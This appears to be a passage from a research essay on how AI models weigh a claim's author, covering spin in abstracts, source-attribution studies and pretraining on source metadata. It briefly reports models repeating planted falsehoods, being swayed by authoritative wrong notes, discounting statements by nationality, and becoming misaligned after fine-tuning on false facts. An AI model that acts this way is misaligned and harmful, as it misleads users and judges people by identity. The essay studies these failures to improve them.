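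The material differed too. Most of the errors Full Fact found concerned images and videos, and OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. A model without access to an image has to rely on what others have written about it. Full Fact also tested the models through developer interfaces, and two of its three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. Google said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the results don't show what the website would have answered on the first day.

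Full Fact counted 39 errors but didn't give the number of correct answers. The failure rate could be high or low, so the result doesn't contradict NPR's.

NewsGuard's figures can't show a clean trend either, because the stories and the list of chatbots changed. They do suggest that chatbots made more mistakes when companies connected them to the web. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, so rebuttals must have risen too, from 51% to 65%. The drop in refusals doesn't fully explain the rise in false answers, because their share also rose among the questions that chatbots answered, from 26% to 35%. This fits NewsGuard's explanation that web search exposed chatbots to planted falsehoods.

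A chatbot's maker can also have a reason to favour the author. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports a 53% failure rate for Chinese chatbots on the Chinese government's false claims, and the companies that build those chatbots answer to that government.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Researchers who run a clinical trial may want to publish a success, and a company that paid for the trial may want to sell the drug. Both have a stake in how readers see the results, even when every number is reported correctly. Spin is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that audits have found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

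Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin influences language models more than clinicians. They used 30 abstracts that described cancer treatments favourably even though the trials had missed their main goal. For an earlier study of clinicians and researchers, Isabelle Boutron's team had rewritten each abstract without the spin. For example, they changed a claim that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator to a statement that it was not more effective. Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each treatment was to benefit patients.

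Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the human experts. It swayed every model more than the experts, even the models that were best at detecting it. Yet many of the models could recognise spin. When asked directly whether an abstract contained it, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. Like the models that found an impossible statistic and still trusted the analyst, they failed to use what they could recognise.

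Some difference between the ratings was reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes added results that the originals had left out. But the human experts read the same pairs and changed their ratings much less than the models did. Neither the models nor the experts learned who had written or paid for the trials, so the experiment measured their response to slanted wording, not to a known stake.

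Asking the models to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the difference to 1.14 points. This worked better than telling them whether the abstract contained spin, which reduced it to 1.94. On 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions, spin raised the ratings by 1.99 points. Asking the models to look for spin first helped less there. The models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

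The spin also carried over into the models' lay summaries. All 22 models summarised the cancer abstracts for lay readers, and three of the models then rated the treatments from these summaries. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. A patient who reads only the summary can't see the original wording that produced the favourable impression.

A model may resist spin better if its task is to check a specific fact. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o1 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. It was right 92% of the time when it read only the abstract's conclusions and 97% when it read the whole abstract. With the whole abstract, it correctly classified ten failed trials that it mistook for successes from the conclusions alone. In six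 of those ten, the conclusions never mentioned the main outcome. An assistant that relies on short extracts in search results could make the same mistake.

Reading the whole abstract still won't reveal every problem. Researchers may plan a trial to measure one outcome, then emphasise another that turned out better. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open models on one step in detecting this, which is deciding whether a planned outcome and a reported one are the same. The best combination of models was right 90% of the time, though answering "different" every time would have been right about 79% of the time.

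### Failures of search and failures of reading

The remedy for a bad answer depends on whether the assistant found only pages written by interested parties, or found enough evidence but ignored the authors' stakes. One way to tell is to keep the same model and change where it gets its pages.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in Iceland before the August referendum on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Google's Gemini answered 287 questions twice for a public information service, once using about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013 and once searching the open web, with somewhat different instructions each time. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers and flagged sources they considered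 unfit.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they read, usually as untrustworthy. In their comments, they objected most often to partisan outlets and opinion pieces, whose authors had a stake in the referendum. The figure for the curated articles was 6%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because reviewers could flag those articles only for being out of date. Web answers with flagged sources addressed the question and read about as well as the others, so the public would have had little reason to suspect them.

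Limiting the model to a vetted collection of old articles kept out partisan pages but left many questions unanswered. Its answers addressed the question 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% when it used the web. When the articles didn't cover a topic, the model usually reported that.

In a separate test, the researchers told Gemini to prefer sites on a trusted list, but the share of its citations that came from those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. Not every site off the list was untrustworthy, but the result suggests that a model can't easily make up for what its search tool returns.

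The spin experiments test only how models read, because every model received the same abstracts and did not need to search. Better search results would not have helped in those experiments, or with the YouTube sponsorship messages, which models judged differently after being reminded of the channel's motives.

Some answers combine both failures. Meta AI told NPR's researchers that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. The magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian sites had spread the claim through a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI had detected that its search produced just one source, but its answer still opened by presenting the claim as reported fact. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

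## When is it wrong to discount a claim because of its author?

A reader that has learned to suspect interested authors may also discount claims that don't depend on the author's honesty. Suppose the filter manufacturer's website points out that a $60 cartridge that lasts 300 litres costs 20 cents a litre, less than bottled water at 50 cents. The manufacturer wants to sell cartridges, but a shopper can check the division and look up both prices, and has to take the company's word only for the 300 litres.

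A reason to distrust an author is also a reason to distrust the author's testimony. But an argument rests on its premises and steps, so a reader who can inspect all of them doesn't need to consider the author's motives. Anyone who rejects such an argument because its author profits from the conclusion commits what logic textbooks call the circumstantial ad hominem fallacy. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, says the textbooks use this name when someone answers an opponent by alleging a self-interested motive or a dogmatic bias.

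A reader can still use an author's motive to decide where to look for mistakes. If a filter company compares its prices with those of bottled water, the reader has reason to check whether it picked an expensive brand. But if the reader finds nothing wrong after checking, the comparison should get full weight.

Whether something counts as an argument also depends on what the reader can check. A 200-page proof is an argument to a mathematician who can follow it, but other readers have to take the mathematician's word for it, so for them it is testimony. A model that can run code and open data files can check claims that most shoppers must take on trust, so it should need to discount fewer of them.

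### When bias is a fair objection

In *One-Sided Arguments* (1999), the philosopher Douglas Walton defines bias as one-sided advocacy of a point of view. Walton regards bias as normal in everyday argument and holds that it does not by itself make an argument defective. It becomes a fair objection when the exchange is meant to be balanced. Nobody expects a filter manufacturer's sales page to give reasons for buying a rival's product, so leaving them out is no flaw in the reasons it does give. If the manufacturer publishes the same text as an "independent buyer's guide", readers expect a comparison and can rightly complain that it is missing. A shopper who asks an AI reader which filter to buy also expects a balanced answer, so the model can use the sales page but has to find the other side elsewhere.

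*Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) gives three questions for judging an attack on an arguer's character, which apply equally well to an attack on motives. Is there good evidence for the accusation? Does character matter in this kind of exchange? Does the critic conclude that everyone should reject the claim, or only that this person's support for it deserves less weight among all the evidence? By these standards, attacking a witness's credibility in court is often reasonable because the jury relies on the witness's honesty.

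One of Walton's examples is a parent who tells her child that smoking is unhealthy. The child answers, "You smoke yourself." If the child means that the argument is therefore worthless, he may be committing a fallacy, since his mother could show him pictures of diseased lungs and they would be just as convincing if she smoked forty a day. If he only means to question her sincerity, he has a point, though she might reply that she has tried to stop and that nicotine is addictive. (Walton calls this kind of attack circumstantial as well, but for him the word refers to a conflict between what people say and what they do, not to a motive.)

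Hitchcock denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy, and Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, argues that many ad hominem attacks are legitimate by ordinary standards of evidence. For an AI reader, this dispute matters less than Walton's third question. An author's stake can justify giving a claim less weight, but it never shows that the claim is false.

### A company paper with public data

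Many documents contain both arguments and testimony. Suppose the manufacturer publishes a paper concluding that its customers' water contains 99% less lead. A public file published with the paper contains measurements on 40 cartridges, which removed 99% of the lead from the first 300 litres of water and 70% from the next 300. The manufacturer also reports in the paper that customers change their cartridges after 300 litres, citing sales records that it keeps private.

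A model can recompute the averages from the file and confirm that the conclusion follows if customers behave as described, so neither step needs a discount. But if customers wait until 600 litres, the filter removes only 84.5% of the lead on average, and they drink more than fifteen times as much lead as the paper implies. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on one sentence about customers' behaviour, which outsiders can't check and the company would like them to believe. The model should apply the whole discount for the company's stake to that sentence.

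The measurements fall somewhere in between. The file is public, but readers have only the company's word that it tested these cartridges as described and left no others out. A laboratory could buy a few cartridges and repeat the test. That makes a false figure riskier for the company, so readers should discount the measurements less.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) recommends splitting mixed cases in this way. The model would ignore the source when it assesses logic and calculations, consider the source when it assesses premises it can't verify, and show the user which parts got which treatment. In the filter case, the model could report that the company's measurements show 99% removal for 300 litres and 70% after that, and that there is only the company's word for when customers change their cartridges. The split also helps a shopper who plans to change the cartridge at 300 litres,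 because they don't need to know when other customers change theirs.

A reader that didn't judge the paper's claims separately might wrongly dismiss the measurements because a manufacturer published them, or repeat the claim about customers because the data were public, even though the data contain nothing about customers.

### Does the name at the top change the score?

If models distinguished arguments from testimony, changing the author's name would not affect how they handled questions they could answer themselves. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) showed a model identical proposed answers, labeled as either its own or another assistant's. The model rated the answers slightly higher when told they were its own, but it corrected every wrong answer in the matched comparisons under both labels.

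*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found much larger effects when a note pushed a model towards a wrong answer. A hedged note from another participant raised the model's error rate from 0.9% to 6.6%. An assertive note from the session organiser in the same place raised it to 49.9%, and adding a false rationale and moving the note before the question raised it to 90.0%. Attributing an otherwise identical note to an authority instead of a participant added about 10 points to the error rate, or about 25 when the note included a rationale. The model could answer nearly all of these questions correctly on its own, so the signature should have made little difference. The experiment covered one model in one language.

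*Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked 505 people to judge news comments, with and without logical fallacies, that were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. It found that the labels biased people's judgements more than they biased language models' judgements. All three studies varied authority or authorship, but none gave the author a stake in the conclusion.

Loi's work comes closer to a stake, because it uses political groups with causes to advance. It began with an exploratory audit of 26 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o rated short policy arguments from 0 to 1, usually under one name after another. An unexpected author lowered Claude's rating in one conversation and raised it in another. Both arguments were about Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing, and Claude rated each 0.65 when it was unsigned. The rating of the argument for keeping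 the brake fell to 0.60 under the name of Saskia Esken, a co-chair of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance. The rating of the argument for loosening it rose to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a fiscally conservative former finance minister, because Claude reasoned that if even Lindner wanted reform, the economic problem must be severe.

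The ratings in each conversation were given one after another, so their order could have influenced them. Loi therefore ran a preregistered study, *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), in which each rating came from a separate request. Five chat models and Jev, a system built for evaluation, gave 2,976 usable ratings of six fixed texts, two each on American AI policy, the German debt brake and Swiss nuclear energy. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments under the names of CODEPINK, an American anti-war organisation, and College Republicans, a conservative student group.

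| Argument | Signed CODEPINK | Signed College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.02 |

Changing the author's name produced a gap of 0.28 on one text and almost none on the other. The texts differ in how well the message fits the author. An anti-war group is an unlikely author for a national-security argument, and some of GPT-6 Sol's written assessments included doubts about whether CODEPINK had really made it. A generally lower rating of CODEPINK would have reduced both texts' scores by about the same amount, and a weaker national-security text would have scored lower under both names by the same margin. Even together, these two effects would not explain why the gap appeared on only one text.

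That doubt was reasonable, since the name was an experimental label. But Loi's concern is that the models give a single number for three separate questions: whether CODEPINK wrote the text, whether CODEPINK is credible on the subject, and how strong the argument is. A stake would not justify the low score either. If an anti-war group really argued for military priorities, it would be speaking against its own cause, which normally gives testimony more weight.

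Every version of the text was signed, so the study can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or College Republicans' name raised it. The two groups also differ in fame and expertise, which Loi did not vary separately, so he treats fit as a supported explanation, not a proven mechanism. He read written assessments for only five pairs of sources, chosen after he had collected the data, and a model's stated reasons may not have produced its score. A simple rule against unexpected authors also doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated two German political groups differently depending on the text, even though Loi had placed both on the same side of the debt-brake debate.

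The effect also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol each showed a content-dependent gap of more than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below 0.05 on every pair tested, though Loi warns that a small gap doesn't prove they ignore sources.

### From stake to identity

Discounting a claim because of its author's stake can easily turn into discounting it because of who the author is. For example, the Chinese government has a stake in how people see Taiwan. If an AI reader assumes that Chinese people share their government's interests, it will end up judging a stranger by nationality.

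Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, measured how an author's stated nationality affects models' judgements of a text. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, then rated their agreement with each under ten conditions, including no author, "a person", and "a person from" China, France or the United States. With no author, agreement averaged more than 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered it in all four models. Agreement from DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, fell by an average of about 6 points across all topics. On international politics, it fell by 24 points, compared with 14 for Grok 2 and fewer than 3 for o3-mini.

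DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained the zero by saying that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA", because the idea did not match the American system.

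Germani and Spitale argue that the cause is an assumption that people agree with their governments, rather than hostility towards Chinese people. The models may have absorbed this assumption from their training text or from later training to handle politics cautiously. The paper's examples support this explanation, as does the fact that the effect depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors. Whatever the cause, marking down a Chinese citizen's public support for Taiwan's independence is the opposite of what the author's stake would justify. That person has a lot to lose, so the statement is better evidence of sincerity than the same words from somebody in Paris, though the merits of the case for independence don't depend on who makes it.

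In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for the wrong a speaker suffers when a hearer, out of prejudice, believes her less than she deserves. One of Fricker's examples comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in Alabama refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape. Robinson has a stake in being acquitted, which might justify a modest discount. But the jury disbelieves him because of his race, and could cite his stake as a respectable excuse.

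Likelihood ratios can be used to tell the two kinds of discount apart. Owning the filter company changes the likelihood ratio of a claim about the filter, but being Chinese doesn't. Nationality may help predict someone's opinions, but the fact that a person will probably hold a view isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

Loi therefore adds a safeguard for models that reason about what an author would be expected to say. The model must base the expectation on the author's documented commitments, record and public statements, and must state it so that others can challenge it. CODEPINK's published campaigns are a fair basis by this test, but the description "a person from China" gives the model almost nothing to base an expectation on. Telling a model that identity is irrelevant may not be enough. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that, among people, unconscious bias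 can make a personal attack effective even when the audience recognises the attack as irrelevant.

### Small faults that buy trust

Readers who give extra weight to admissions can also be exploited. Loi cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose guide to persuasion advises people to admit a weakness before presenting their strengths, because the audience may take the admission as a sign of honesty and become more receptive to what follows. A filter company might therefore say "Our filter is slower than most" before making its claim about lead.

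The admission is good evidence that the filter is slow, even if the company made it to win trust. How strongly it also suggests that the company is honest depends on how often honest and dishonest companies make such admissions. Suppose 40% of honest companies and 10% of dishonest ones admit that their filters are slow. The admission then multiplies the odds that the company is honest by four. If dishonest companies learn Cialdini's trick and confess as often as honest ones, the multiplier falls to one, and the admission is no evidence of honesty.

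The sales a company risks by admitting a flaw are therefore more informative than the admission's tone. Admitting that the filter is slow risks very few sales, since buyers would notice on the first day and few would choose another brand for that reason. Saying that the filter stops removing lead in hard water could lose the company every customer in a hard-water region, so a dishonest company would be much less willing to admit it.

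Loi doesn't think an admission stops counting as evidence because it was meant to persuade. A company may publish the hard-water warning partly to look trustworthy and still be harmed by it. He thinks a reader should ask whether the author really made the statement, whether it harmed the author's interests, and whether that harm is a reason to believe the author on this subject. When the reader can't tell, it should report the uncertainty instead of automatically giving the author extra credibility. His preregistered study did not test whether models do this, because measuring extra credibility would have required unsigned texts for comparison. Lindner's higher rating shows only that Claude could make such an inference in one case, about a change of mind that the researcher had invented.

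### Ignore sources, or attend to them by rule?

More broadly, Loi proposes that developers write down how their models should weigh evidence. He takes the idea from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022 for training models on explicit principles about harm, honesty and helpfulness. He argues that models currently follow unstated policies that can conflict. Claude Sonnet 4 ended one of his audit conversations by agreeing that an argument's strength doesn't depend on who makes it, and another by stressing the importance of considering the source, but it never explained when each rule applies.

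Loi compares two policies. Under the first, which he calls Platonic, a model ignores sources by default and judges only reasoning and evidence. The same text then always gets the same score, which anyone can test by changing the author's name. Nobody loses credibility for being Chinese, and a forger gains nothing by adding a professor's signature. The policy is correct in mathematics and logic, and Loi accepts it there.

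A reader that ignored who was speaking would misjudge testimony. It would give a seller's praise of a filter the same weight as an independent tester's, when the tester's deserves more.

Under the second policy, which Loi calls Liberal and prefers, a model takes sources into account using explicit rules that people can inspect and dispute. He judges each rule by asking whether people who want a healthy, self-correcting exchange of information could reasonably reject it. They could reject a rule that let a model's reasons stay hidden, for example, because nobody could then correct its mistakes. They could also reject one that ignored what an author stood to lose by speaking, because it would discard evidence. Loi concedes that a more sophisticated Platonic policy might include fixed rules about expertise and admissions. He replies that what people and institutions stand to lose by speaking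 out varies too much for anyone to list in advance, so a model has to reason about each case.

That freedom is also the main danger of his approach. *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, says that people easily switch between discounting the views of those affected by a policy, because they are biased, and giving those views extra weight, because they know the subject best. It predicts that most people will choose whichever principle favours their own side. Tenants who describe their landlord could get either treatment. Loi requires models to apply the same reasoning to progressives and conservatives, and to companies and activists, which rules out the crudest form of this switching. But he accepts that two models following his principles could reach different judgements about the same source. He has not turned the principles into standards that an auditor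 could apply, or shown that current models can follow them.

Fixed rules look more practical for commercial claims than Loi allows. It is usually easy to see that a company gains from praise of its own product, though it may be hard to say what a politician loses by breaking with a party. Auditors already work with written rules about such evidence. The rules would have to be specific, since a general instruction to be wary of authors could produce blanket distrust. They would also be easy to test in simple cases. If a German and a Chinese manufacturer make the same claim about their own filters, and nothing else distinguishes them, a model should discount both equally. If an independent laboratory makes the claim, the model should discount it less. The model should accept that a $60 cartridge lasting 300 litres costs 20 cents a litre, whichever of the three does the calculation.

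## What do models learn about authors from their training documents?

A model needs some idea of how a manufacturer differs from a laboratory to treat their claims differently. It gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in billions of documents.

Suppose one of these documents is the filter company's product page. After the words "Our filter removes", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make "99% of lead" more probable. It would make the same adjustment if the true figure were 70%. The training objective does not distinguish "the company says that p" from p, because the model only has to predict what the company writes.

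Pretraining can reward a model for learning how much sellers exaggerate, but only if the documents include enough independent reports. Suppose the sales pages for a hundred filters all claim 99%, while independent laboratory reports on the same filters average 85%. A model that has learned this pattern will predict the next laboratory report better, because it will expect a figure near 85% even after training on a sales page that claims 99%. If only the manufacturer has written about how long a cartridge lasts, pretraining doesn't reward the model for doubting the manufacturer's claim.

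Even then, the model has learned what two kinds of document tend to contain. When a shopper asks how much lead the filter removes, 99% is a good prediction of the figure in one kind of document, and 85% of the figure in the other. Which figure the model gives depends partly on how it was later trained to answer questions.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Prediction alone sometimes favours the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have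 produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

When the false solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the false solutions followed the consistent rule, no model preferred the correct solution, whose share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. The shares fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter. However, the correct solution kept a small advantage over a different false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem.

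Errors caused by an author's stake are more like the consistent rule than the random errors. A careless typist may report too much lead removal or too little, but a seller's mistakes mostly make the filter look better. If that comparison holds, we can't expect a model to reject these errors just because they are false. Krestnikov's models were tiny, though, and their training documents didn't indicate who wrote each solution, whereas real documents usually do.

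Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models use such signs. They fine-tuned (further trained) LLaMA 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces, written in different styles. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons, and than the social media version in 60.7%. It preferred correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5%. Since the people didn't exist, only the writing could have produced these preferences.

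Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour documents with features that usually accompany agreement with other documents. To test this, they attributed conflicting facts to two groups of invented newspapers and varied how many unattributed biographies supported each group. The model had almost no preference when support was equal, but when one group had more support, the model also favoured that group's claims about other people, even though no other documents supported those claims. The same method could reverse the model's preference for newspaper style over novels if nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels.

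This is a sensible way to learn reliability when the documents are independent. But a model that counted retailers' copies of the manufacturer's figure would learn that the manufacturer is usually right. Similarly, repeated text in a prompt swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested. A press release has another advantage because its author can write it in the style of a newspaper.

### A source's record, learned across documents

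In 2023, two groups of researchers tested whether a model could learn that a source was reliable and apply this to new claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote questions and answers about the aliases. Separate documents defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two random strings of letters. Definitions that began with the first string always matched the answers, while those that began with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second string might identify "abc" as Socrates when the answers described someone who had lived in Britain.

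The strings meant nothing in themselves, so the model could learn which to trust only by connecting definitions with answers in other documents. The researchers then trained it on definitions of new aliases, with the same two strings but no questions or answers. Although all the new definitions were correct, the model answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

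In another version, the strings did not perfectly predict whether a definition was true. When each string accompanied true definitions half the time, the model ignored the strings. When the reliable string accompanied true definitions 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false definitions that carried it more than the true definitions that carried the unreliable string, even though the answers in its training data contradicted those false definitions.

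When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on new definitions that carried a string it had never seen than on those with the reliable string, which is hard to explain. So on this test, the model seems to have relied less on definitions with the unreliable string, but no more on those with the reliable one. When the model was instead trained on everything at once, it did better with the reliable string.

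The researchers also probed the model's internal activity while it answered questions. In the standard set-up, the probes couldn't detect which string had introduced an alias. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model applied its discount during training and then had no usable record of where the definition came from. Such a model couldn't easily correct its answer if it later learned that an apparently independent laboratory belonged to the filter company.

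In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions, each agreeing with one of the outlets. The researchers set TechNews's reliability by choosing how often these descriptions agreed with it, then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

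| How often TechNews was right | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned which outlet to follow, even when that outlet was wrong a quarter of the time. A reader who must choose one description should always choose the more reliable outlet's, so the 92% doesn't mean that the model relied on TechNews too much. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the model discounted the outlet's claims by the right amount. That would require checking whether it was about 75% confident in its choice. The model also only had to recall the descriptions. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive.

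Both experiments measured general reliability, and the one with the two outlets excluded the effect of a stake by design. A stake makes an outlet's mistakes predictable, but the researchers chose at random which outlet was right about each chatbot, so nothing about a chatbot could help the model predict TechNews's mistakes. A suitable test would make TechNews accurate about every chatbot except those its owner sells, and then check whether the model distrusts it only on those. Nobody seems to have run that test, and the work from 2025 and 2026 closest to these experiments has taken up other questions.

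### Training with the source attached

Developers could make this kind of learning easier by telling the model where each document comes from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, did this so that a model could cite the training document behind its answer. They gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people an identifier and trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the documents and identifiers together. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions with citations, and tested it on the other half.

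Putting the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document worked badly, probably because the model then associated it with the whole document instead of with individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. When the model's answer was right, its first citation was also right 47.3% of the time. It also answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. But the repetition lengthened the text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A less demanding method, in which the model recited the rest of the document before naming it, also gave reasonable citations.

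A model with this ability could tell a shopper that its 99% figure came from the manufacturer's page, which would let the shopper discount it. But the model would not have learned to discount the figure on its own. Each fact in the experiment appeared in only one document, and the correct answer was always the one in that document, so the training never rewarded the model for doubting a source.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) wanted models to learn more from the same amount of text. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put the address of each document's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The model could use the address to predict the text but wasn't trained to predict the address. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

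A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to match the first model. The researchers ran each experiment only once, though the method also helped at other model sizes and with other collections of text. Putting a web address in the prompt could also change how the finished model performed. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

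The model had therefore learned that different sites contain different kinds of text. But discounting a site's claims requires more than knowing what it tends to publish. The seller in the earlier example praises 98% of good filters and 85% of bad ones, so she praises 89% of all filters when 30% are good. A model could learn to predict praise on 89% of her pages without learning whether she exaggerates or stocks good filters. To find the likelihood ratio, it would have to connect her pages with other evidence about the same filters, as Krasheninnikov's model connected definitions with answers.

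Gao and colleagues also found that meaningless codes worked in place of real addresses, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from grouping documents by source. Grouping could help a model learn that one site is often wrong, but if a filter company also owned an "independent buyer's guide" at a different address, the model would treat the two sites as unrelated.

Adding addresses may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested the method on text generated by artificial grammars. The method improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones, because it weakened the models' ability to infer a document's hidden properties from a little text. If this also happens with ordinary text, a model trained with addresses might be worse at recognising a sales page from a two-line extract with no address.

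### Documents marked as false

If identifying the author isn't enough, developers could label doubtful documents directly. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models absorb false facts from fine-tuning, tested the most extreme label, a clear statement that the document is false. The researchers added these labels to synthetic documents that presented invented facts as true, then fine-tuned models on the documents. The labels weakened the resulting beliefs only when the facts were egregiously false. Training on the other facts still made the models more likely to treat them as true.

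When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimers and identified the contents as false. Either they didn't use this ability during training, or they used it and learned the claims anyway.

Telling a model instead to pretend that the false information was true did work, and training on the documents no longer implanted the belief effectively. This may be because the instruction already gives the model a reason to produce the text, so training puts less pressure on it to change what it treats as fact. A sales motive might explain a product page in the same way, but the study didn't test that.

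The wording of a warning may matter too. On the forum LessWrong, a user called gabeorosan reported fine-tuning experiments in which models mostly ignored a bare statement that a document was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or adding a credible expert's denial, reduced belief significantly, even though the notes were of roughly equal length. The user attributes this to these forms looking more like what models see in pretraining. An informal post is weak evidence, but this one suggests that naming an author can work better than labeling the document false. However, a fiction writer, unlike a salesman, isn't trying to convince readers that the text is true.

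These experiments also need a way to separate what a model outputs from what it represents as true. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measured both after fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on false facts. Every fine-tuned model gave its false fact in answers to new questions, but the models differed in how strongly the true fact still outweighed the false one internally.

Models that still represented the true fact more strongly tended to be more misaligned, meaning that their behaviour conflicted with what developers intended. A false fact about Pluto was an exception, producing more misalignment than this pattern predicted. If the pattern holds for commercial claims, training a model to repeat a seller's figure that it represents as false could make the model more misaligned, as well as teaching it a wrong answer.

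### What models know about sites and newspapers

Ordinary pretraining teaches models a good deal about sources. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open models to judge the authority of 10,000 web domains. They compared the answers with PageRank, a score that is high for sites with many links from other important sites. The highest rank correlation was 0.75, from Qwen3-32B, which saw only the domain names and compared them two at a time.

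That is much higher than the 0.41 correlation between models' ratings of news sites and an expert-based reliability score, but the tasks were different. Yao and colleagues built each list with one domain from every PageRank level, so the models could get much of the order right by separating famous sites from obscure ones. PageRank also measures prominence rather than accuracy, so a large shop can have a very high score even if it profits from every product it recommends.

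Adding text from the web pages usually made the models agree less with PageRank. When Qwen3-8B scored a whole list at once, its correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.29, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.74 to 0.63. Yao and colleagues conclude that authority is distinct from the style of the text. But a model that agrees less with PageRank may still be judging well, because the text might reveal that a heavily linked site is selling something, which a reader should take into account.

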